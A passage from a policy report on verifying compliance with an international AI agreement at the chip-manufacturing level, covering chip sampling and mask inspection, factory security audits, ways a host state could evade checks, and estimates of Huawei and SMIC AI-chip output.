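The problem is easier than this suggests because every wafer exposed with the same mask carries the same pattern, so fabs do not alter chips one at a time. If a fab used an altered mask set for half of its production, inspecting five random chips would give a 97 per cent chance of catching it. Inspectors should take each chip from a different batch, since a second chip from the same wafer would mostly repeat the result of the first.

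Inspectors may not have to destroy valuable chips. A die that failed its electrical test normally has the same printed pattern as its working neighbours, including any changes made to the mask set, so inspectors could choose from dies that the plant was going to throw away.

Whether sampling is worthwhile also depends on how many chips a cheater needs. Harack and colleagues think random inspection could constrain a state that has to modify a lot of hardware, but would be useless if a single altered device could give someone access to a whole cluster's data. Training a large AI model illegally takes many chips, so sampling is more useful against that threat than against espionage. Ansari argues more generally that treaty hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection against tampering. A 95 per cent chance of detection might satisfy that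 standard, but it would apply only to the chips from which inspectors drew their sample, which would exclude any that the fab kept off its books.

### Testing chips without destroying them

A functional test checks what a chip does without opening it. For example, inspectors might give a chip an expired licence and see whether it stops working. Plants already test every die electrically, so adding such a test would cost little, and the chip could still be sold afterwards. Unlike a photograph of the cells, the test covers the firmware and keys installed at the time.

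Passing a test shows that the security function worked in the cases tried, but not that the chip has no hidden way around it. If a secret 128-bit number unlocked the chip, testers would have about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. Tests often miss even ordinary defects, which nobody designed to avoid detection. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* finds that defective data-centre chips get past manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow.

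### Checking the masks

Inspecting the mask set would cover far more chips, since one set can print very many dies. Mask makers already have machines that scan masks for defects, and the masks remain usable afterward. There seems to be no public estimate of what it would cost to let foreign inspectors do this. Much of the difficulty would probably be political, because an advanced mask set contains the chip's complete physical design and the foundry's methods for printing it. Because the foundry adjusts the layout, inspectors would also need software they trust to predict what the masks will print.

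Masks that pass inspection would print the approved pattern, but the fab could have used other masks while the inspectors were away. Fabs measure wafers repeatedly during production. In their patent *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues (2021) propose turning those measurements into a three-dimensional image of the chip and comparing it with one made from the design file. A swapped or additional mask should then show up as a difference. For a treaty, the weak point is that the measurements would come from the fab's own instruments.

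| Method | Cost | What a pass shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive imaging | The chip, plus days to years of microscope time | The imaged layers match the layout | Unsampled chips, firmware, keys |
| Functional test | Low, and the chip survives | The function worked in the cases tried | Hidden circuits and rare triggers |
| Mask inspection | No public estimate; exposes the whole design | These plates would print the approved pattern | Use of other plates, firmware, keys |

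The methods work better together. Inspectors could check the masks first and then image small areas of a few dies from different batches to see whether the wafers matched. Functional tests on a larger number of finished chips would cover the firmware and keys installed at that point. However, all three methods rely on the approved design or its specification to decide what is correct, so adding more checks of this kind would not expose a flaw that inspectors had approved at the start.

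### The Oxford study of verifiable manufacturing

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers attacks at every stage from design to manufacturing and identifies those that would do the most damage. Its threat model is broader than that of the Bochum experiment, in which only the fab and the transporters could cheat. The study concludes that no existing countermeasure gives enough protection by itself.

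They recommend defence in depth, meaning several layers of checks, so that one layer may catch an attack that another misses. Applying every check to every chip would be too expensive, so they would set tiers of assurance according to how critical a chip is. The strictest checks would apply to the products and production steps where a successful attack would have the worst consequences.

Under an AI agreement, the top tier would presumably include any chip that enforces the rules on other chips, such as a guarantee processor, along with the equipment that installs private keys. Inspectors might review the chip's design line by line, check every mask set, and take images of samples from each batch. An ordinary AI chip might get functional tests and an occasional teardown. Phone processors made in the same fab might need only enough checking to confirm that they are phone processors. This approach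 depends on putting chips in the right tier, and a state that wanted less scrutiny would have a reason to argue for a lower one.

Secrecy is the other obstacle. Harack and colleagues expect companies and governments to intensely resist any mutual checking of advanced chip production that would reveal trade secrets. Ilhan and colleagues suggest having neutral third parties do the verification and sharing data in ways that protect private information. A neutral body could compare a chip with its design and tell the other states only whether it passed. Fewer people would then see the design, but the body's staff would need experience with advanced chips, and most people with that experience work for the inspected companies or their competitors. The body could rely partly on audits of a factory's procedures, which reveal less about any particular chip.

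## How factories that make security chips are audited today

Factories that make chips for bank cards and passports already let in outside auditors, who check their procedures under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. To evaluate a bank-card chip, a laboratory attacks samples and tries to extract their secrets. It also visits the places where people design and make the chip, because a thief with the layout or a few unfinished chips could use them to prepare an attack.

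The attack on the samples is a product test, and the visit is a process audit. Auditors judge whether the factory's way of working would produce the approved chip every time, so their findings can apply to chips not yet made, but only while the factory keeps working that way after they leave. A product test depends much less on how the factory operates, but it gives direct evidence only about the samples.

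Under the guidance in Common Criteria's *Site Certification* (2007), a foundry can obtain a certificate for its site that later product evaluations reuse. A foundry with many customers then does not have to repeat the same audit for every product.

Van Swieten's *Experience with the JIL document* notes that the standard requires only "sufficient" security measures at a site. European certification agencies, chip companies and laboratories therefore agreed on a more concrete list, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023). An earlier version became mandatory for smart-card chips in July 2013, for a two-year trial. The December 2023 version is still marked "trial use", although the European Union's certification scheme has adopted a version of the list, ENISA's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023).

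### Who orders the audit and who carries it out

The company that runs the factory applies for the certificate, usually because its customers want one. The Dutch chip company NXP was a key reason GlobalFoundries had its Dresden fab certified, according to Evertiq, an electronics news site. GlobalFoundries spent between €1 million and €10 million over two years to improve the fab's security and computer systems.

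TSMC reports that ten of its fabs had passed site certification by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) by February 2024. They include an advanced packaging plant and Fabs 18A and 18B, which belong to the complex where TSMC runs its five- and three-nanometre processes. Auditors have therefore been inside the kind of fab that matters most for an AI agreement, though their purpose was to protect security chips.

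Private laboratories audit the factories. In France, the company seeking certification chooses the laboratory, under the procedure in *Certification critères communs de la sécurité offerte par les sites* (2025), published by the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The company can stop the evaluation at any time and can ask ANSSI to keep the certificate and report confidential. ANSSI officials may attend the site visit, but only as observers. If the laboratory's verdict is a fail, ANSSI encourages the laboratory to work with the company on fixing the problems. ANSSI reviews the laboratory's final report and issues the certificate.

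Visits are infrequent, and the factory knows about them well in advance. ANSSI's *Visite de l'environnement de développement* (2025), which sets the French rules for visits, requires the laboratory to submit its programme for approval at least a month ahead and lets evaluators reuse the results for up to two and a half years. In Germany, the Dresden fab's certificate ran from March 2024 to May 2026 (BSI 2024), and its successor runs until June 2028 (BSI 2026). If a wafer takes three months to make, a fab could complete about eight successive batches in the two years between visits. Sites audit themselves in the meantime. Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry with a French certificate, holds weekly security meetings and an internal audit once a year.

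### What a site certificate covers

The Dresden certificate covers only the named site and only the manufacturing phase of a chip's life. Other companies in the supply chain need their own certificates. BSI (2023) certified a mask workshop in Dresden that GlobalFoundries owns jointly with Toppan Photomasks, and BSI (2025) certified a plant near Munich that grinds wafers and cuts them into dies. BSI (2024) specifies which buildings and floors the auditors evaluated at GlobalFoundries' fabs in Singapore.

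Auditors check a factory against its site security target, a document in which the factory lists what it protects, from whom and how. *Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025), written by an employee in the company's quality department, describes two of its fabs in Wuxi, near Shanghai. The French laboratory SERMA evaluated the fabs against this document, and ANSSI (2025) certified them in November 2025 for data preparation and wafer fabrication.

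This is useful evidence for a treaty because it shows that a Chinese fab will accept an evaluation by a foreign laboratory, supervised by a foreign government agency, if it expects to benefit. A smart-card factory in Huangshi, China, also has a French certificate, according to ANSSI's *Giesecke+Devrient (China) Technologies Co., Ltd. Huangshi Branch* (2025).

But the certificate doesn't cover the fabs' capacity, their customers, or how advanced their other chips are. Five months after ANSSI signed it, the US Department of Commerce asked three American toolmakers to stop shipments to Hua Hong. The likely reason, according to Prague Security Studies Institute's *Hua Hong* (2026), was to slow China's development of cutting-edge chips. The request is consistent with the certificate, since a fab can protect its customers' designs while making chips that another government objects to.

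### The steps of an audit

In France, the laboratory reads the factory's documents before a visit, and the factory fills in its part of a checklist. The purpose of the visit is to check whether the documents match reality. At an opening meeting, the auditors agree on a timetable and on whom they will meet, so that those people are available. They then interview staff, check records and watch demonstrations. The visit is a form of managed access because the auditors must keep to matters relevant to the evaluation.

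The customer's layout file is one of the first things to protect. According to Fei, Hua Hong requires signed and encrypted transfers of sensitive data, assigns the keys for opening files to individuals, and checks that the data it receives matches the customer's description. The Joint Interpretation Library recommends a checksum, hash or signature for data in transit. Almost the same steps would work for an agreed on-chip measure. An inspector could ask which file the foundry received, who opened it and which mask set was made from it.

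The European requirements call for two lines of physical defence. The first detects intruders, for example with sensors on a fence. The second is a barrier, such as a reinforced wall, that must take longer to breach than the guards take to arrive. The access system logs every attempt to enter, and high-security areas should require a second proof of identity besides the badge, such as a PIN or fingerprint. For an on-chip measure, the same controls would protect the mask store and the rooms where staff install firmware or keys.

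Some of these rules would hinder inspectors. Visitors are escorted at all times, and their routes should keep restricted areas out of sight. But following these rules has also given certified factories long practice in showing outsiders one product line without revealing another customer's secrets.

Hua Hong tracks wafers and dies under a policy called zero balance. The fabs trace each sensitive item individually, whether it works or is defective, and either an automated system or two employees confirm the transfer at every handover. Under the European requirements, the production system should also allow only the planned steps, in the right order, and document each one. A treaty body could ask for the same records for every AI chip, but it would still have to compare them with the physical stock.

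When goods leave, the recipient should get a list of the boxes, seal numbers, number of pieces, route and driver, and should confirm that everything arrived intact. Hua Hong identifies the recipient by an address the customer supplies, which can be changed only through a controlled process. The auditors can therefore confirm that wafers go to the right address without learning who will use the finished chips. Inspectors verifying an agreement against unauthorised distribution would also need to know who those users are.

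Factories need to handle rejected chips as carefully as good ones, because a thief can study a broken chip. In the example in the European requirements, a rolling mill shreds the wafers and chips so that every edge of every die is cut three times. Staff etch the pattern off old masks or shred them, and cameras record the destruction. The factory should be able to trace every piece. Under an AI agreement, the same procedure would let inspectors subtract failed dies from the number of chips in existence. Inspectors would want to choose their samples for imaging before the mill shreds the chips.

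Key loading usually happens elsewhere, and Hua Hong's certificate does not cover it. The most relevant European rules are for "hardware devices with security boxes", products that rely on a protective enclosure. Auditors must visit the places where engineers develop such a device, where workers do the final assembly, and where somebody loads the first keys, but they do not have to visit every factory that makes an ordinary component for it. An AI chip in a tamper enclosure would be a product of this type, so inspectors with limited staff could start at those three places. Two authorised people should be present whenever anyone handles critical material.

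Auditors can interview employees to find out whether they know the procedures and follow them. The factory should already have checked its employees' references and criminal records, bound them to confidentiality and trained them every year. An inspector could use the same interviews to ask how staff install the agreed firmware, or what they do when a chip fails its licence test.

Auditors also check records, such as access logs. If 5 per cent of a fab's handover records were faulty, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty record. Sampling works well for finding careless errors but poorly for finding a deliberate forgery, because the forged record would look like the others unless an inspector could compare it with something outside the fab's control.

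The French auditors sort their findings into remarks, which do not block the certificate, and non-conformities, which block it until the factory has dealt with them. If a factory can't fix a weakness in time, the laboratory can still close the finding, provided the weakness threatens only the secrecy of a design and the company accepts that testers will give the chip no credit for that secrecy in later product tests. A treaty could similarly require on-chip measures to remain secure even if a hostile state has the complete layout.

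### Trusted foundries in the United States

The US Defense Department accredits its suppliers through an office called the Defense Microelectronics Activity. The programme began with IBM's fabs in 2004 and expanded to other foundries, mask makers, packaging plants and test houses. Like the European audits, it mostly assesses people and procedures, but its aim is to keep tampered chips out of military systems, and it can require security clearances. The American government is both the customer and the host state, so it can vet staff and prosecute anyone who cheats, which a treaty body could not do in another country. Accreditation has left the department with a limited choice of advanced fabs. In recent years it has sought to buy chips from commercial fabs and rely more on evidence about the chips themselves, which is closer to the position of a treaty inspector.

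### Certified chips that turned out to be insecure

Two well-known failures involved security chips from the German company Infineon. In 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that Infineon's software for generating encryption keys produced weak ones, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the matching public key. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards as a result. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered private keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions while they signed messages. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations.

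A factory audit could not have caught either flaw, because the factories correctly made what the designers had approved. The product evaluations should have caught both flaws but did not. An on-chip measure could fail in the same way if its approved licence-checking software contained a mistake.

Failures at certified factories are harder to judge from outside. A company that expects to fail an evaluation can end it early, and a company that completes one can keep the report confidential. The lack of public scandals is therefore only weak evidence that the audits work.

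### A host state that directs the deception

Fei lists seven threats to Hua Hong's fabs: an ordinary burglar, a well-equipped professional burglar, a hacker, a careless employee, unauthorised staff or contractors, a bribed or blackmailed employee, and an attack on a shipment. The list does not include the company's management or the Chinese government. The European requirements address similar threats, and give an individual hacker and a criminal organisation as examples of a deliberate attacker.

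This makes sense for bank cards, because a fab that let thieves copy its customers' chips would lose those customers. Under a treaty, however, management might divert chips on the government's orders. Requiring two employees to confirm each handover protects against bribery, because a thief would have to bribe both. But if their employer ordered the diversion, both would sign the false record and the guards would let the chips leave.

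| Check | How a host state could defeat it | What might make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the layout file | Show the approved file and print another | Compare the file with chips from production |
| Access logs and cameras | Edit the records | Cameras that inspectors own, at the exits |
| Two people at each handover | Give both the same orders | One of the two works for the inspecting body |
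| Sealed shipments | Issue false seals and papers | Inspectors' seals, and confirmation by a recipient abroad |
| Destruction of rejects | Shred other scrap for the camera | Inspectors count the dies and watch |
| Key loading | Keep a copy of each key | Chips generate their own keys on equipment that inspectors have checked |
| Background checks | Hire people loyal to the state | Nothing obvious |

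The checks that would work best if the host state tried to cheat are those where someone outside its control holds part of the evidence. For example, a recipient in another country can report how many chips arrived, and the fab cannot alter that number. The two-person rule might even become stronger than it is today, since employees of rival governments have less reason to collude than two colleagues do. But inspectors would have to be present at every important handover, so a visit every two years would not be enough.

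Inspectors would also need to verify the machines they relied on. Hua Hong's security target excludes the integrity of production and test machines from its list of assets, although the site has measures to protect that integrity. A treaty inspector who used wafer counts or test results from those machines would have to consider that the machines might have been altered to deceive inspectors.

The penalties would have to change as well. ANSSI can re-examine a site if it suspects that the company gave inaccurate information. After finding a breach, it normally allows 30 days for corrections, and it can suspend the certificate for up to 42 days or withdraw it. A foundry that loses its certificate loses business, but a state that wants secret AI chips might accept that. The draft agreement's rule that unmonitored plants must stop making AI chips would be a heavier penalty. A treaty also could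 not let the inspected side choose its auditor, stop the audit or keep the result secret from the other members.

Even friendly governments limit how far they trust each other's evaluations. BSI's *Site certification* explains that the international recognition agreements do not automatically cover site certificates, so the agency certifying a product decides case by case whether to accept one. For products, the European agreement covers levels up to the highest of the standard's seven assurance levels, but the worldwide agreement covers only the first two. The United States and China would probably have to send inspectors jointly or each repeat the other's checks.

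All of these checks apply only inside the audited area. At the Singapore site, that area covers only certain floors of certain buildings. A host state could process wafers on another floor or at a plant it had never declared.

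## Estimating capacity at SMIC and detecting undeclared plants

For several years, analysts have tried to estimate from outside the factories how many AI chips China can make. They focus mostly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascends. An inspecting body would probably face similar uncertainty about any fab it could not enter.

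### From wafers to chips

Most estimates of a fab's output start from the same formula:

*good dies per year = wafer starts per year × dies per wafer × yield*

The number of dies per wafer depends mainly on geometry. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so dividing by the 814 mm² of an Nvidia H100 die gives almost 87. Fewer than that fit, because rectangular dies leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. The standard approximation subtracts the dies lost there:

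*dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)*

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of the die. For the H100, this gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 whole dies per wafer. A line that starts 10,000 wafers a month prints about 7.6 million die sites a year. It would produce 1.5 million good dies at a yield of 20 per cent and 4.5 million at 60 per cent.

Yield is the hardest of the three numbers to learn from outside. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that only about 20 per cent of SMIC's seven-nanometre chips were fully functional, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. The usable share is probably higher, since Huawei may be able to sell dies with a few faulty sections.

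Yield also depends on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, and a die of area *A₁* has yield *Y₁*, then a die of area *A₂* has yield

*Y₂ = Y₁^(A₂ / A₁)*

Epoch AI applies this rule to a Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm². If 70 per cent of those processors work, the same defect density implies a yield of 12 per cent for an 800 mm² die.

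A fab's output can change a lot with no change in wafer starts. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density, a wafer would yield about 14 good dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller. Switching to the smaller die would multiply production by about three and a half, and the fab would look the same from outside.

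To estimate the number of finished 910Cs, an analyst has to halve the number of dies and then allow for packaging losses. CSIS's industry sources said that roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. On these figures, a line that used 10,000 wafers a month for 910C dies would produce about 640,000 finished chips a year.

The formula is also useful for checking published claims. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, states that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month. But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every die works. The intended figure is presumably millions per year.

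### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The lowest estimate came from Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Department of Commerce, who spoke to Congress in June 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year. The Indian magazine Swarajya quoted Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be at or below 200,000.

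Later estimates were higher. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice its 2025 output. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, uses a median and a high scenario for each year. In July 2026, the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources expected about 1.5 million Huawei AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025.

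| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, quoted by Swarajya | 200,000 at most | None given | "Production capacity" for Ascends |
| IEEE ComSoc, from Bloomberg | About 300,000 | 600,000 | Ascend 910Cs only |
| McGuire | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Scenarios for Huawei's AI chips |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | All Ascends in 2025; for 2026, 910Cs with Chinese-made memory |
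| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All Ascends, from every source of memory |
| UDN, from the Wall Street Journal | About 750,000 | 1.5 million | Huawei's AI chips |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's figures cover only the Ascend 910C, which explains just some of the gap, since 653,000 of the 805,000 chips that Patel and colleagues count are 910Cs. Their total also includes chips with dies that TSMC made and Huawei stockpiled, so it is not an estimate of SMIC's production.

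How much SMIC made is even less certain. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the earlier 910B in 2025, though Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of either. He points out that the Ascend 950 is less powerful on paper than the older 910C, which might mean that SMIC could not make the 910C's dies in quantity. An inspector could settle the question by reading SMIC's mask records.

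The two estimates for 2026 differ fivefold, mainly because of their assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory and have only what Chinese companies could make, so they forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million includes 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with memory from old stocks or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 with memory smuggled in 2026. The remaining 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, close to the total that Patel and colleagues forecast.

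When capacity is growing, estimates of chip output also need to account for production time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months from wafer start to packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. Chips finished in 2026 would then come from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026, so an analyst who used SMIC's 2026 capacity would overestimate that year's output.

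Analysts also misreport each other's estimates. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, although Patel and colleagues put that year's total at 805,000. McGuire's range looks more like their forecast for 2026.

In testimony to the US Senate, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 on paper, so the range would correspond to roughly 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s.

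The close agreement between the estimates of 800,000 and 805,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. According to its methodology, Epoch AI takes the Huawei volumes in its chip sales data from third-party analysts, and its forecast for Chinese memory starts from SemiAnalysis's numbers. Several of those making the estimates also have a stake in the result. Kessler's department runs the export controls, McGuire wants to keep them, and SemiAnalysis wants them tightened.

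The highest and lowest estimates for 2025 differ by about 600,000 chips, while under the draft agreement on superintelligence even a thousand hidden H100s would matter. Outside estimates can show whether a country's production is growing, but they are far too rough to show whether it is keeping to a quota.

### What the lithography machines allow

Analysts also disagree about the number of wafers. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for seven-nanometre and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, an estimate they call conservative, and expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by UDN, put the 2025 figure for all of China at about 30,000. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) says Nikkei's sources gave a figure of less than 20,000 in February 2026. These sources may define "advanced"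 differently, but on any definition an inspector inside the fab could estimate capacity more accurately by counting machines.

The number of lithography machines, or scanners, limits how many wafers a fab can process:

*wafers per month ≤ machines × wafers exposed per hour × working hours per month ÷ exposures per wafer*

Suppose a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 600 hours a month. It can make 120,000 exposures in that time. If each wafer needs 20 exposures on that type of machine, one scanner can support 6,000 wafers a month, and ten can support 60,000.

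Multiple patterning lowers this limit. When the lines on a layer are too close together for a machine to print in one exposure, the fab splits the pattern between several masks and prints them in turn. If ten of the 20 layers in the example needed three exposures each, the total would rise to 40 exposures and each scanner could support only 3,000 wafers. SMIC depends on this technique because export controls have kept it from buying EUV machines, which would need fewer exposures. UDN reports that people in the industry call this way of getting more out of old equipment "carving".

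An inspector therefore has to know the process as well as the number of machines. The inspector can learn most of this from the mask set, since an extra exposure normally needs an extra mask. But some forms of multiple patterning use a single exposure and then double the number of lines by depositing and etching material. A fab using them might run short of etching machines before scanners, so the inspector would have to repeat the calculation for each important type of machine and take the lowest result.

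Older machines can make AI chips. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML's NXT:1980 scanners can make seven-nanometre chips, and probably finer ones if cost is no concern, yet export rules allowed them into China and even into certain SMIC plants. A state that wants AI chips for strategic reasons may well accept slow production and poor yields. If an agreement required states to declare only their newest machines, capacity estimates would be too low.

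Inspectors can be more confident in this ceiling than in an estimate of output, because it doesn't depend on yield. But without knowing the yield, they can't calculate how many working chips the wafers contain. The ceiling also covers everything the scanners print, which at SMIC includes a lot of phone processors.

### Memory and packaging as a second ceiling

For most of 2025, memory seems to have limited Huawei more than SMIC did. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped about 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the date when they took full effect. Since a 910C uses eight stacks, 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips if none were lost. In general:

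*finished chips ≤ memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip × share surviving packaging*

Epoch AI used similar reasoning to estimate how much of the stock was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei had received 80 per cent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's earlier chips would have used about 7.6 million, allowing for packaging losses. The remaining 2.8 million could supply 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would survive packaging.

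This result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stock. If Huawei had received 90 per cent, it could have made 410,000 more chips rather than 280,000 more. An inspector could determine the share from the delivery records of the memory makers and packaging plants.

Smuggled memory is harder to include. Epoch AI estimates it from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China. It attributes revenue above the normal level to smuggling and converts that revenue into memory at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

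The production limit implied by memory supply can also change when a company redesigns its chips. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for running leading language models at scale. Huawei then designed a version of the Ascend 950 for prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt, where slow memory matters less. Epoch AI expects that version to make up half of Huawei's production in 2026, and a limit based on high-bandwidth memory would have left it out entirely.

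Memory factories can also change what they make. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had a capacity of about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and less than half of that could produce tens of millions of high-bandwidth memory stacks with the right tools. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI put the wafers going into such memory at only 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, rising to 100,000 by 2028. Inspectors would need to watch for existing lines being converted, which an outsider could easily miss.

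Packaging capacity could also limit chip output. Patel and colleagues report that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are preparing to stack memory made by CXMT, so inspectors would have to count those companies' plants too. A country can finish only as many chips as the lowest of its limits on dies, memory and packaging allows.

A memory shortage may only delay chip production, because a fab can store dies until memory arrives. Patel and colleagues estimate that with enough memory, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. Inspectors would have to count stored dies as potential chips.

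### Phone chips and AI chips on the same line

Inspectors can also infer little from a fab's capacity about what it is making. SMIC uses the same family of processes for Huawei's phone processors and its Ascends. Tom's Hardware reports that the AI chip designer Cambricon competes with Huawei for the same wafers. Patel and colleagues say that Ascends receive a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity because small phone dies make better business sense. At the yields above, one wafer gives about 320 good phone processors but only 14 good 910C dies, enough for seven chips.

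This allocation could change quickly if strategic priorities shifted. If SMIC devoted 10 per cent of 45,000 wafers a month to the 910C, it would get enough good dies for about 380,000 chips a year before packaging losses. Devoting all of them would yield enough for 3.8 million. Switching wafers to the 910C would require masks for that chip but no new building. Patel and colleagues argue that China could accept making fewer phone processors at SMIC, because the Chinese phone companies Oppo and Xiaomi can still have theirs made by TSMC.

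Inspectors would therefore have to report how many AI dies the fab could make if it switched completely, as well as how many it makes now. Other states' warning time would depend on how long production takes. If JP Morgan's estimate is right, inspectors who noticed the switch as the first wafers started would have about eight months before the first Ascends were ready.

### Two fabs joined by a bridge

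Counting a site's machines requires knowing where the site ends. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), another SemiAnalysis report, describes two SMIC fabs joined by a wafer bridge, where an automated overhead track can carry wafers between the buildings. The report argues that the two form a continuous cleanroom and are effectively one fab, though American export rules treat them as separate.

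One of the buildings works on advanced chips and is on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import machines that would be useful for both. The report suggests that SMIC sends advanced wafers across the bridge to use those machines. This is plausible, but the evidence is the track and SMIC's incentive to use it. The report gives no record of an advanced wafer crossing the bridge.

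A treaty that identified declared sites by address or legal owner would have the same weakness. The host state could declare the first building and omit the second, and inspectors would underestimate their combined capacity. A better definition of a site would include every building that wafers can reach without passing a monitored exit. Inspectors could then use a camera above the bridge's track to count every carrier that crossed.

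Other plants could cooperate without a bridge, presumably by having workers move the sealed wafer carriers by van. Satellite images in the same report show Pengjin, a company that was not on the Entity List, building a fab across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that was on the list. The report also identifies a new fab belonging to a company called Pensun beside an SMIC plant. Companies can also have machines delivered to a warehouse and install them in a different fab later.

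SemiAnalysis concludes that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume they cannot control how a machine is used once it has entered the country. For a treaty, this would mean registering every suitable lithography machine in a state by serial number, whichever building it is in. Inspectors would have to visit many plants that make chips for cars and household appliances, and the plants' owners would object. Limiting the register to machines that can print the finer layers would reduce the number of visits, but it would still have to include some fairly old models, such as the NXT:1980.

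Companies' own names for their processes are no more reliable than addresses. According to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, American rules restricted CXMT's memory process in 2022, but in 2023 a new method of calculating its dimensions put it just outside the limit. CXMT hadn't changed the process, but had started calling it 19-nanometre instead of 17 or 18.5. The draft agreement on superintelligence uses a 28-nanometre limit for some of its trade rules, and would need to specify how to measure it.

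### How the Huawei-linked plants came to light

The plants that Huawei reportedly controls are a useful test of whether outsiders can find an undeclared fab, although Huawei had no treaty obligation to declare them. In the 2024 report, Patel and colleagues credit earlier accounts by Bloomberg and Nikkei Asia and a letter from a US congressional committee to the Secretary of Commerce. They added a partial family tree of companies, satellite images, and an estimate that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

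The network grew after that. In 2025, Patel and colleagues described large new cleanrooms under construction and a growing number of shell companies. They also reported suggestions that the fabs they believe Huawei owns could together make more than SMIC in 2026. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs dedicated to Huawei could overtake comparable lines at SMIC once fully operational.

Journalists found signs of the network within a year or so of its first large purchases, which is somewhat encouraging. But the buildings were never hidden. It was harder to establish who controlled them and what they would make. A state violating a treaty would have more reason to conceal both, and nobody knows how many smaller plants the same methods have missed.

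SMIC's technical progress came to light through its products. CSIS used the seven-nanometre chip in a Huawei phone as evidence of what SMIC could make. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reported that the research firm TechInsights had examined another Huawei phone and found a chip made with an improved version of SMIC's process. Anyone could buy the phones, but if a state kept illegal AI chips in its own data centres, a foreign laboratory might never obtain one.

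### What outsiders can and cannot see

Wasil and colleagues say states could look for chip factories by satellite, using ordinary and thermal images. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, and a large fab takes years to build and equip, so there is plenty of time to photograph it. The images can show a new cleanroom building, an extension or a covered bridge to the plant next door, but not whether the machines inside are making seven-nanometre AI chips or much older chips for cars. A new production line inside an existing building would not show up either.

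Equipment sales are more specific evidence. Few companies make the most important machines, and they often report revenue by country. A large purchase by an unknown company is a good reason to investigate. Customs records can help trace the delivery, although Wasil and colleagues discuss them mainly as a way to track AI chips and other data-centre parts.

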